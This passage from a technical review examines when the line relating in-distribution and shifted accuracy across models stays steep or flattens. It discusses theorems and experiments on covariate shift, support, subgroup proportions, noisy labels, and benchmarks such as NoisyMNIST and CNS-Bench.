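shifted error = E₀ + slope × original error

where E₀ and the slope do not depend on the number of features. If the total variance stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. It is given by

slope = (ω + φ × average of r/(φ + cλ)) / (ω + φ × average of λ/(φ + cλ))

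Here φ is the number of input dimensions per training example, ω depends on the nonlinearity in the network, and c is a positive constant shared by all the networks. Dividing by φ + cλ gives more weight to directions with a small λ, where a hard shift has its extra variance.

In the example with variances 4 and 1, taking φ = 2 and a linear network gives ω = 0 and c = 1. The slope is then 1.5 for the swap, which is the hard shift, and 0.92 for the easy shift. The line is steeper under the hard shift, so reducing the original error reduces the shifted error by a larger amount.

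This need not contradict the claim that larger shifts flatten the line, because squared error can grow without limit, while accuracy has a ceiling and a chance level. Tripuraneni and colleagues point to ImageNet results in which the slope is above 1 for greyscale images and below 1 for photographs that annotators matched to their labels especially often. But those are raw slopes, and the agreement might not hold on probit axes, where the slopes for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 fall below 1.

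The proof assumes no regularisation and more random features than training examples. The relation stays nearly linear with some regularisation, but is strongly curved with too few features. A shorter paper by Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, covers only shifts that keep the total variance the same. The ranking of shifts by difficulty also leaves many pairs unordered, and which shift in such a pair causes more error can depend on the network's size or nonlinearity.

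Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, find that whether a shift helps or hurts can also depend on the number of dimensions. They study linear regression with more dimensions than training examples, using the smallest weights that fit every training label exactly, noise included. The training data have k strong directions and many weak ones. With n training examples and an effective number R of weak directions, the error from fitting noise is, up to constants,

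k/n + n/R before the shift, and a × k/n + w × n/R after it

where the shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by a and that of the weak ones by w.

With n = 60, k = 10, a = 2 and w = 0.1, the same change in variances lowers the approximate noise error from 0.77 to 0.39 when R = 100, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.33 when R = 6,000.

The theory assumes that the training and test data share their principal directions. In experiments on real images, which may not meet this assumption, Mallinar and colleagues found that blur reduced the error of such models and noise increased it.

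### Models that make similar mistakes

Mania and Sra's theorem requires that the models make similar mistakes and that the shift is small, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

The second condition applies to every pattern of successes and failures among three models, except all right and all wrong. If a pattern has probability p before the shift and q after it, the condition is

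(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, this holds with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008.

Neither condition is enough by itself. Suppose each stronger model gets right everything the weaker ones do, both before and after the shift. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could still become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. The earlier example of models with independent mistakes shows that the second condition is not enough.

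When both conditions hold, and the first holds exactly, some line passes within

(25/64) × (range of accuracies) × (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 + 3 × max(ν₁, ν₂)

of every model. For ImageNet models between 21% and 83%, this is about 11 points. The real models are much closer to their line than that, so the theorem explains only part of the regularity.

The theorem's second condition also restricts the slope. Suppose the models are perfectly ordered and ν₁ and ν₂ are zero. The accuracy gap between two models is the probability that the stronger one is right and the weaker one wrong. The shift can multiply this probability only by a factor between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, so the raw slope between any two models must lie in the same range, which is 0.69 to 1.38 with the ImageNet-V2 values. With the measured ν₁ and ν₂, the range widens to roughly 0.48 to 1.54 for models ten points apart in accuracy.

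In the perfectly ordered case, a raw slope of 0.2 therefore requires δ₁ to be at least 0.8. Any shift that flattens the raw line that much is automatically large by this measure, so using δ₁ to test whether large shifts flatten lines would be circular.

### What training leaves undetermined

None of these models treats the edge of the training data as special. The theorem in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* does, for logistic regression whose training inputs all lie in a subspace W of the input space. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a weighted sum of training inputs. Such a sum lies in W, so training never alters the part of the weights perpendicular to W. Inside W, the training loss has a single minimum w*, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. For an input x, write x = p + q, with p in W and q perpendicular to it. The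 trained model's score is then

score = w*·p + w₀·q

where w₀ is the vector of initial weights. The second term is zero for inputs that stay in W.

The theorem needs one more assumption to give a slope. Suppose that, for an input with a given label, the first term has standard deviation S and the second adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation T. This noise divides each model's probit value by √(1 + T²/S²). If T/S is the same for all models, the points lie on a line whose slope is 0.71 at T = S, 0.45 at T = 2S and 0.20 at T = 5S. Since T grows in proportion to the distance from W, the line flattens as the models extrapolate further.

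That outcome depends on the initial weights. If they are zero, the second term is zero, so leaving the subspace doesn't affect the score. If they come from pretraining on relevant data, the second term may point towards the correct label, which would raise accuracy. T/S may also differ between models. Those with larger trained weights have a larger S, so the same initial weights affect them less.

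The theorem requires the training inputs to lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space. It also requires the training loss to have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would always reduce the loss on such data. Deep networks are not linear, and their training does not strictly separate what it changes from what it leaves alone, so the paper uses the theorem as a guide for experiments on pretrained networks.

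### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose a more direct way for the line to become flat. They find that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often approach the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For an ordinary classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

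They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, including ImageNet-Sketch and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. For each shift, they trained a simple domain classifier and used its average confidence to score how unfamiliar the shifted data were. The higher the score, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant.

Kang and colleagues then found that unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals in the networks' later layers, because their features were less aligned with the directions that the weights amplify. Each layer also adds constants called biases, so when the signal is weak, the output depends mostly on the biases. When they removed the signal at one of the last layers, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

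Their theory covers two-class networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and that train in infinitesimally small steps on an exponential loss. It has three parts:

- If a network fits its training data well, ordinary inputs produce large features on average.
- In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer's weights come close to passing on only one direction. If an input's features mostly miss that direction in any layer, the final output is small.
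- If the last layer has a bias, it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the boundary. It approximates the best constant if those examples have the same class balance as the full training set.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs miss the important directions, since training never optimises the network for such inputs. The theory does not prove this hypothesis.

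If the outputs became exactly constant, each model would give every input the same label. With K equally common classes, every model would score 1/K and the accuracy line would be flat. But outputs can move closer to a constant without reducing accuracy. For example, a network whose probabilities for two classes go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% still predicts the same label. Accuracy falls only when something else, such as a bias towards one class, outweighs the shrinking signal.

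A simple two-class example shows how this could flatten the line. Suppose the signal shrinks by the same factor for every input while the bias stays fixed, and let h be the bias divided by the standard deviation of the shrunken signal within each class. Then

shifted accuracy = ½Φ(z + h) + ½Φ(z − h)

because the bias helps on one class and hurts on the other. The table assumes that h is negligible before the shift and the same for both models after it.

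| h after the shift | 80% model | 95% model | Probit slope between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 95.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 70.2% | 86.8% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 56.1% | 68.1% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 50.8% | 54.4% | 0.11 |

The slope falls towards zero as the signal weakens. If h were zero throughout, the slope would stay at 1 until the signal disappeared. The line flattens here only when the signal shrinks and no longer outweighs the bias.

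The drift also has exceptions. On images of handwritten digits altered to fool the network, the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew larger. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant under blur but away from it under impulse noise. The noise raised its age estimates, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

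The unfamiliarity score comes from a domain classifier, so it can be high even for a distinctive subset of the training data, which the network probably handles well. The experiments also compare individual networks' outputs with a constant and do not measure the slope across many models.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, far from the training data, very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any straight path away from the origin. Their outputs can therefore keep growing, whereas Kang and colleagues describe outputs that settle near a constant.

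The two results are compatible if they concern different ways of moving away from the training data. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the output and leaves the predicted label unchanged. If only the last layer has a bias, doubling the input strengthens the signal relative to the bias, which is the opposite of the drift. The signal shrinks when an input's features become less aligned with the directions that the weights amplify, so the direction of a shift can matter more than its size.

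## Tests of shifts inside and outside the training support

A direct test of premises 1 and 2 would compare the slopes of two accuracy lines for the same models, one from inputs inside the training support and one from inputs outside it. The closest experiment is in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, which applies both kinds of shift to ImageNet. It mainly tests whether pretraining helps, so it measures effective robustness rather than how much the line flattens.

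### Four synthetic shifts of ImageNet

The researchers modified ImageNet in four ways. When they used a tint, each pixel became 75% its original value and 25% the tint colour.

| Shift | Original data | Shifted data | Support | Largest increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-linked tint | Half the images have their class's own colour, half a random colour | Every image has a random colour | inside | 2 times |
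| Class frequencies | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | The shares swap | inside | 4 times |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Every image has a random colour | outside | unlimited |
| Vertical flip | Upright images | Upside-down images | outside | unlimited |

The last column is calculated from the settings and gives the factor κ from the guarantee for in-support shifts. A model's error can therefore at most double under the first shift and quadruple under the second. Both shifts are in-support even by the exact definition. The other two are out-of-support for most images but perhaps not all, since an upside-down photograph of a plate seen from above could look like an original.

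For each shift, the researchers trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, from scratch on the original data. They tested it at different points between the 50th and 85th of its 100 passes through the data. On probit axes, the accuracies followed a strong linear relation under all four shifts, including those that required extrapolation. But the paper gives no slopes, so the lines for unseen tints and flips could be flatter than those for the other two shifts.

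Checkpoints from one training run are also an easy case, because they share most of what they have learned and their accuracies probably cover a narrow range late in training. Miller and colleagues found that checkpoints often lie on the same line as other models, but models with different architectures might scatter more.

The researchers then fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, on the original data in several ways. The fine-tuned models' effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. This agrees with the paper's theorem, in which pretraining can change a model's behaviour only outside the subspace that contains the training data.

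Changing the strength of the in-support shifts produced two exceptions. Pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the original images were tinted with their class's colour. Randomly tinted images were then rare in training, and the researchers suggest that the shift was close to out-of-support. The linear relation became weak when the rarer 500 classes supplied only 10% or 15% of the original images.

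The second exception is more relevant to the accuracy line because this in-support shift weakened the line, while both out-of-support shifts left it intact. A likely reason is that in-distribution accuracy contains little information about accuracy on rare classes. Suppose two checkpoints both score 70% on the common classes, but one scores 40% on the rare classes and the other 45%. If the rare classes supply 10% of the original images and 90% of the shifted ones, the checkpoints differ by only half a point in-distribution (67.0% and 67.5%) but by 4.5 points after the shift (43.0% and 47.5%). The points scatter because small differences in in-distribution accuracy accompany large differences in shifted accuracy.

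### Sorting natural images by support

The researchers also sorted the images of three natural test sets individually: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R. For each set, they trained a classifier to tell its images from 100,000 ImageNet images, then converted the classifier's probabilities into a density ratio:

p_original(x) / p_shifted(x) = [P(original | x) / P(shifted | x)] × [P(shifted) / P(original)]

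The second factor corrects for the sizes of the two datasets. An image counted as in-support if the ratio was at least 0.2. If the datasets are the same size, this means the classifier gives the image at least a one-in-six chance of coming from ImageNet. The researchers calibrated the probabilities and scored each image with a classifier that had not been trained on it.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
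|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

They also tried ObjectNet and a set of video frames, but fewer than 50 images in each counted as in-support.

A density ratio is only a rough guide to support, because it compares how common an image is in the two datasets. In the example of the two wildlife reserves, night photographs rise from 10% of the training data to 70% of the test data, so their ratio is 0.14. Under this rule they would count as out-of-support, even though the training data includes them.

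The ImageNet-V2 split looks doubtful for a similar reason. If the estimated ratios are right, a region that contains 81% of ImageNet-V2 contains less than 17% of ImageNet. That would make the two datasets fairly easy to separate, yet people find it hard to tell in-support examples from out-of-support ones. The classifier may have detected a difference that has little to do with extrapolation.

The researchers fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models against it. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the pretrained models' average effective robustness was much higher on out-of-support images than on in-support images. On ImageNet-V2, it was small for both kinds of images. The best pretrained model was only 1.8 points above the baseline on the full ImageNet-V2 set, although the largest model tested had a billion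 parameters and had trained on 2 billion captioned images.

Out-of-support images are usually harder, which leaves more room for improvement. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers measured each image's difficulty as the share of baseline models that got it wrong. They then reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. Effective robustness fell but stayed well above its in-support level on both ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R.

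### What effective robustness can reveal about the slope

The paper plots accuracy on each split against ImageNet accuracy, but its text doesn't give the slopes. A comparison using the sketches would be unreliable anyway. There are only 162 of them, so the accuracy of a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and they cover at most 162 of the 1,000 classes.

Effective robustness does not determine the missing slopes. Suppose a pretrained model scores 85% on ImageNet and 60% on a split where the line predicts 45%, so its effective robustness is 15 points. It would be 15 points whether the line predicts 40% for a weaker model at 75% on ImageNet (a raw slope of 0.5) or 20% (a slope of 2.5).

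The results do support the related claim that part of the accuracy lost on out-of-support images comes from missing data, and that pretraining can recover some of it. Extrapolation therefore seems to lower the line for models trained from scratch. It would also flatten the line if strong models lost more accuracy than weak ones, but the paper does not measure this.

The paper has two further experiments relevant to the accuracy line. In one, the researchers trained hair-colour classifiers on photographs of women only and tested them on men. Men are outside the support of that training set, but accuracy on men was still linearly related to accuracy on women among models trained from scratch. A pretrained model was above that line.

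The other used FMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image dataset where models must handle both later years and underrepresented regions. The researchers compared pretraining with a method that retrains a network's last layer so that every region has equal weight. Both raised the accuracy of the worst region above the line, and they mostly corrected different images. A natural shift can therefore contain both an extrapolation problem and a bias problem, and its slope will reflect both.

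### Changed subgroup proportions

Premise 1 says that in-support shifts keep the line steep. Simple arithmetic shows that they need not. Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the original data and a minority group 10%, and the shift makes them equally common. No input becomes more than five times as frequent, so the shift is in-support. If moving from one model to another changes majority accuracy by A points and minority accuracy by B points, then

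raw slope = (0.5A + 0.5B) / (0.9A + 0.1B)

| Change in minority accuracy per point gained on the majority | Raw slope |
|---|---|
| +2 | 1.36 |
| +1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| −0.5 | 0.29 |
| −1 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.71 |

Even without extrapolation, the line is flat when the minority loses exactly what the majority gains, and it slopes downwards when the minority loses more.

*Accuracy on the Curve* tested shifts of this kind on six datasets. The researchers trained 500 models on each, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In three of the datasets, the group was linked to the label. For example, 88% of the cats in one training set were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors. In the other three, one group was just rarer. For example, one dataset had 1,200 photographs and 600 cartoons, with no link between style and label.

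On the datasets without a misleading link, the relation between majority and minority accuracy was slightly curved on percentage axes and linear on probit axes. On those with a misleading link, it was curved on both kinds of axes. Over part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, while elsewhere both accuracies rose together. The slope of a single fitted line would therefore depend heavily on which part of the curve the models came from.

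A controlled experiment varied how strongly a misleading cue was linked to the label in the training data. Models had to decide whether the subject of a CIFAR-10 picture moves by air or land, and the cue was whether it was an animal or a vehicle. Every training set had 10,000 pictures, split equally between the two labels, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the pairing of cue and label changed. The accuracy line curved more as the link grew stronger.

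The curve also appeared in networks trained from scratch, so it was not an artefact of pretraining. Three equally large groups of photographs, cartoons and sketches also gave a curved surface, so the effect did not require groups of unequal size. The curve persisted under three training methods designed to resist distribution shift.

The choice of models does not force this pattern either. A classifier that picks at random between two models for each input falls on the straight line between their two points, and changing the odds moves it along that line. The trained models were well away from such lines.

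The paper explains the gap between groups with a theorem for two labels and two groups:

accuracy gap = [P(Y=1)P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)P(Z=0))] × |π₁ − π₀| × |TPR − TNR|

Here Y is the label and Z the group, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each label that belong to group 1, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on the two labels. Suppose 90% of air pictures and 30% of land pictures show vehicles, the rest show animals, and a model gets 95% of air pictures and 75% of land pictures right. If the labels are equally common, the accuracy gap between vehicles and animals is (0.25/0.24) × 0.6 × 0.2, or 12.5 points. The model scores 90% on vehicles and 77.5% on animals because most vehicles are in air pictures, which it classifies more accurately.

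This theorem assumes that pictures with the same label have the same distribution in every group. A model then could not tell from a picture whether a cat is indoors, so the theorem does not cover models that rely on the background.

The misleading link also interferes with label-free estimates of the slope. Models that rely on the same wrong cue agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. On the datasets with such a link, the agreement points were above the accuracy points, so the method of Baek and colleagues would overestimate accuracy on the shifted data.

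### Noisy labels

The line can also reverse when training labels contain errors. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The features that determine the correct answer do not predict the wrong labels, so a network has to fit those labels using *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task. A shift in those features can then change its predictions.

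Their theory describes this for a linear classifier. The shift leaves the useful features alone and moves k nuisance features that the classifier uses. If the weights on these features have sizes between τ and M, the shift turns a positively classified input negative with probability at least

1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

Here γ is the average amount by which the shift pushes against the weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score of any input. The bound applies when C is below kτγ. For example, if the classifier uses 100 nuisance features with weights of size 0.05, and the shift pushes each feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the total push is 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25. An input with a score of 1 drops to about −0.25 and changes label, while one with a score of 2 keeps its label.

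More training data can lower accuracy under shift when some labels are wrong. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because the classifier had more wrong labels to fit and so relied more on the nuisance features. With clean labels, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

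Sanyal and colleagues found similar reversals on two image datasets. On Colored MNIST, where each digit's colour is a misleading cue, the relation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. They also trained about 400 models on a version of the satellite dataset with a misleading link between region and label.

| Wrong labels added | Misleading link | Every training label fitted | Relation between the two accuracies |
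|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | positive |
| yes | yes | yes | negative |
| yes | yes | no | positive but weaker |
| yes | no | yes | almost none |

The reversal on this dataset therefore needed wrong labels, a misleading link and an exact fit to the training data. Sanyal and colleagues plot the relations but report no slopes.

Each of the three experiments has a weakness as a counterexample to premise 1:

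- In Colored MNIST, digits with matching and mismatching colours are both common in training, so the shift is in-support. It is not purely a covariate shift, though, because the training labels include errors and the shifted test labels do not.
- The satellite test images come from later years than the training images, so some of them may be out-of-support.
- The simulated shift is in-support only in the formal sense that Gaussian data reach everywhere. Each nuisance feature moves by 0.8 standard deviations, which is unremarkable alone. But with 100 features moving together, the data end up 7.9 standard deviations away in the direction of the shift. The simulation also computes the shift from each trained classifier's own weights, so different classifiers face different shifted data. An ordinary accuracy line tests every model on the same data.

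The evidence from changed subgroup proportions is stronger, since both groups appear in training and all the models face the same test set.

### Interpolating and extrapolating known factors

When researchers control how the images vary, they can place test inputs inside or outside the training range deliberately. Schott and colleagues did this with four image datasets, training on about 30% of the possible images and testing on the rest. The models had to estimate factors such as an object's size or position. Their score for each factor was

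R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

This R² measures how accurate the estimates are, unlike the R² of an accuracy line. A score of 1 means the estimates are perfect, and a score of 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

On two of the four datasets, scores fell much less for interpolation than for extrapolation, relative to a random split of the same images. On simple rendered scenes, models interpolated almost as well as they performed on the random split when one factor was unfamiliar. On artificial faces that varied in age, hair colour and smile, scores dropped slightly for interpolation and much more for extrapolation. On the other two datasets, flat shapes and photographs of real objects, scores dropped sharply for both interpolation and extrapolation.

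Schott and colleagues suggest that the rendered scenes were easy because the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place. A model can read each colour from a fixed spot in the image. In the photographs, it first has to find the object.

Schott and colleagues measured how far models' estimates of unfamiliar values drift towards the training average. They divided the estimate's distance from that average by the true value's distance from it. For example, if the training sizes average 3.5 and a test object has size 8, an estimate of 5 gives a ratio of 1.5/4.5, or 0.33. The ratios they found were mostly between 0 and 1.

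Different models also made similar errors. On three of the four datasets, any two models' estimates had a correlation of at least 0.57 with each other, but −0.48 or lower with the true values.

This could plausibly produce a flat line. If every model estimates about 5 for an object of size 8, a model that measures familiar sizes more precisely will be barely more accurate on the larger object. But Schott and colleagues did not plot one score against the other across models, so their study shows that performance falls without establishing that the slope does. Such a plot could use their tests with a single unfamiliar factor, which score each model on familiar and unfamiliar factors at once. Scores from the random split would not work as the horizontal axis, because those models trained on different images.

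### Functions outside the training range

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, varied the range of tasks instead of images. They studied *in-context learning*, where a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. They gave a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, 30 input-output pairs from an unknown function and had it predict the output for a new input.

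In training, the coefficients that set each function's coarse shape came from the range −1 to 1. Three of the test ranges were inside the training range (0 to 1, 0.5 to 1, and 0.75 to 1), one was partly outside it (0 to 2), and one was entirely outside it (1 to 2). These settings vary shift size and support separately, since the range from 0.75 to 1 is a severe shift that requires no extrapolation.

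The theory behind the experiment treats the edge of the support as special. It bounds the Transformer's excess error on the test tasks by

4R√((χ² + 1) × E) + 2B

where R limits the size of the functions' values, E is the Transformer's excess error on the training distribution, and B is the error that even the ideal predictor for that distribution makes on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift. If the shift changes one coefficient, the three inside ranges multiply χ² + 1 by 2, 4 and 8. Once part of the range is outside the support, χ² is infinite and the bound says nothing.

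Inside the support, the bound gives premise 1 some backing. Reducing E by a factor of four halves the first term, so a better fit to the training tasks tightens the bound on the shifted error. But the bound quickly becomes loose. If ten independent coefficients all move to the range from 0.75 to 1, the first term grows by a factor of about 33,000.

Ma and colleagues found that the Transformer's error stayed close to its unshifted level under the mildest of these shifts, to the range from 0 to 1. They measured mean squared error for a single trained network, so these tests also give error levels but no slope across models. Running them on many Transformers of different quality would give one line for each range, so the slope under a severe in-support shift could be compared with the slopes under out-of-support shifts.

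## Experiments that raise corruption or shift severity step by step

Increasing the severity of a single kind of shift is the most direct test of premise 3, because only the size of the shift varies and researchers don't have to choose a feature-space distance. If premise 3 is right, the accuracy line should get flatter with each increase in severity.

One benchmark of generated images, described below, gives a slope for each severity level. The other experiments mainly give accuracies or R² values, which are less direct evidence about the slope.

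### Corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images

Miller and colleagues ran almost 40,000 evaluations on the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Eight corruptions, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, gave an R² of about 0.94 or higher on probit axes. Gaussian noise gave one of the worst fits.

To find out why, they compared two kinds of noise of similar magnitude. *Isotropic* noise changes every pixel independently and by the same typical amount. *Covariance-matched* noise varies in the same way as the CIFAR-10 images, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise. This agrees with their Gaussian model, which also predicts that the slope falls as matched noise gets stronger. A comparison at one magnitude cannot test the predicted fall in slope.

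For many corruptions, the points fit a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, and Miller and colleagues do not explain why. They discuss how well a line fits the points for each corruption, but do not track its slope from severity level 1 to level 5.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found much tighter linear fits for *adversarially trained* models, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The table compares R² for some CIFAR-10 corruptions.

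| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Impulse noise | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Glass blur | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Pixelation | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The values for standard training come from Miller and colleagues. Some differ from the figures above, probably because they cover a different selection of models. They also use probit axes, while the values for adversarial training use percentage axes. Percentage axes usually give a worse fit, so the axes probably don't explain the better fit with adversarial training. The suggested explanation is that corruption harms standard models very unevenly, and adversarial training reduces both the harm and the variation.

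*OODRobustBench* also reports that how well the line fits is only weakly related to how much a shift lowers performance. Noise lowered the performance of the adversarially trained models relatively little but gave some of the weakest fits. The fit was fairly strong for a set of artistic renditions, which lowered performance the most.

The same study measured accuracy on images altered by an attacker. For fog on ImageNet, the raw slope of this accuracy was only about 0.1, so ten more points without fog correspond to about one more point with fog. The slope may be this low partly because accuracy under attack can be very low in fog, and percentage axes compress differences near zero.

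### Noisy digits

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The resulting dataset, NoisyMNIST, has ten noise levels. The standard deviation of the noise rises by 0.08 per level, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, then tested them at every level. By the practical standard for support, level 1 is inside the training data and levels 2 to 10 are outside. They used ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to resist distribution shift. They trained 20 models with different settings for each method. The table gives the average accuracy of each method's three best models at level 4, for ordinary training and four of the other methods.

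| Training method | Small network, levels 4 / 5 / 6 (%) | ResNet-50, levels 4 / 5 / 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 / 47.7 / 26.5 | 97.4 / 84.0 / 54.8 |
| VREx | 90.1 / 74.3 / 53.4 | 64.6 / 32.1 / 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 / 57.7 / 35.7 | 97.8 / 92.4 / 76.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 / 84.1 / 69.2 | 85.4 / 49.2 / 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 / 78.7 / 58.6 | 78.8 / 50.6 / 30.5 |

With ordinary training, the small network loses 30 points between levels 4 and 5 and another 21 between levels 5 and 6. These drops may be slightly exaggerated, because choosing the best models at level 4 favours those that happen to do well at that level.

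Accuracy can stay high beyond the training range, however. An ordinary ResNet-50 still scores 97.4% at level 4, where the noise is four times as strong as any it saw in training, but loses 43 points over the next two levels. To compare ordinary training with CAD, Li and colleagues visualised which parts of the image each model used. The ordinary model relied on small local details, which strong noise destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the digit's overall shape. The breaking point therefore seems to depend on when the noise hides the cues a model uses, which need not be where its training data end.

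Training on both ends of the severity range does not always produce good accuracy in the middle. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well at milder noise levels. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits, training on clean and strongly rotated digits sometimes lowered accuracy on slightly rotated ones. This counts as interpolation under the factor-range rule, because the slight rotations lie between the training angles.

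Pretraining did not protect against mild noise either. A CLIP network with only its last layer trained on clean digits was as accurate without noise as a network of the same design trained from scratch on clean digits. At level 1, the mildest noise, the gap between them had grown by more than 40 points. An accuracy plot that pooled these models would have widely scattered points at that level.

### What a changed ranking implies

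The ranking of the methods also changes with the noise level. In the small network, CAD is 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 but 10.6 points behind at level 6.

If the points lay exactly on a rising line at both severity levels, the models would be ordered by in-distribution accuracy at both, so their ranking could not change. A changed ranking therefore means at least one of the plots has scatter or slopes downwards. It does not show that the line has flattened, because even a nearly flat line keeps the models in the same order as long as it rises.

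A flatter line makes changes in rank more likely. Suppose two models are one point apart in-distribution. With a raw slope of 1.0, their predicted accuracies under shift are also one point apart, but with a slope of 0.2 the gap is only 0.2 points, and half a point of scatter around the line could easily reverse their order.

The published NoisyMNIST results allow a rough check of steepness, because they cover nine training methods at the three levels. The table of results has no accuracies on clean digits, so the horizontal axis has to be accuracy at level 4. On probit axes, the fitted slopes are:

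| Network | Level 5 against level 4 | Level 6 against level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

A lead at level 4 thus mostly persists at levels 5 and 6. These are not true accuracy lines, since level 4 is already a shift, and each point averages three selected models. But they show little sign of flattening over a range where models with ordinary training lose 40 to 50 points of accuracy.

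### Gradual shifts in generated images

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence against premise 3. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to create 14 shifts of adjustable strength. Eight change the image's style, for example to a cartoon, a tattoo or graffiti. The other six add weather or poor visibility, such as snow, fog or a sandstorm.

For each shift and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a small set of extra weights called an *adapter*. The generator then uses

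weights = original weights + s × adapter

where the scale s sets the strength of the shift. They generated images at s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The adapter is inactive during the first quarter of the generation steps, which keeps the layout of the image similar as s increases. An automatic filter removes images that no longer show the intended class. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images still showed the wrong thing.

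*CNS-Bench* gives the raw slope of the accuracy line for each shift and scale, using 16 models trained on ImageNet. The horizontal axis is accuracy on the real ImageNet validation images. In the graffiti example, the line gets steeper as the scale increases. The models' accuracies on the generated images range from about 91% to 95% with no shift, and from about 60% to 80% at a scale of 2.5.

Graffiti might be unusual, but the published tables also give each model's accuracy averaged over all 14 shifts. Exactly 16 models in the tables used supervised training on ImageNet alone and have both accuracies listed, so they are probably the 16 in the slope analysis. The next table gives slopes calculated from these models' accuracies, with two choices of horizontal axis.

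| Scale | Average accuracy (%) | Raw slope, real ImageNet | Probit slope, real ImageNet | Raw slope, unshifted generated images | Probit slope, unshifted generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 90.9 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.53 | 0.99 |
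| 2.5 | 76.3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.89 | 1.01 |

The average slope against real ImageNet accuracy rises with the scale on both kinds of axes. The graffiti result is therefore not an isolated case, although individual shifts could still behave differently from the average.

### Why the slopes rise

The line against real ImageNet accuracy is already shallow at a scale of 0, before any of the 14 shifts is applied. Moving from real photographs to generated ones is also a shift, and the generated images are easier to classify. ResNet-18 scores 71.5% on ImageNet and the largest DeiT3 model, a vision transformer, scores 85.1%. On unshifted generated images they score 90% and 92%, so a gap of almost 14 points shrinks to 2. Making the images harder separates the models again, which raises the slope.

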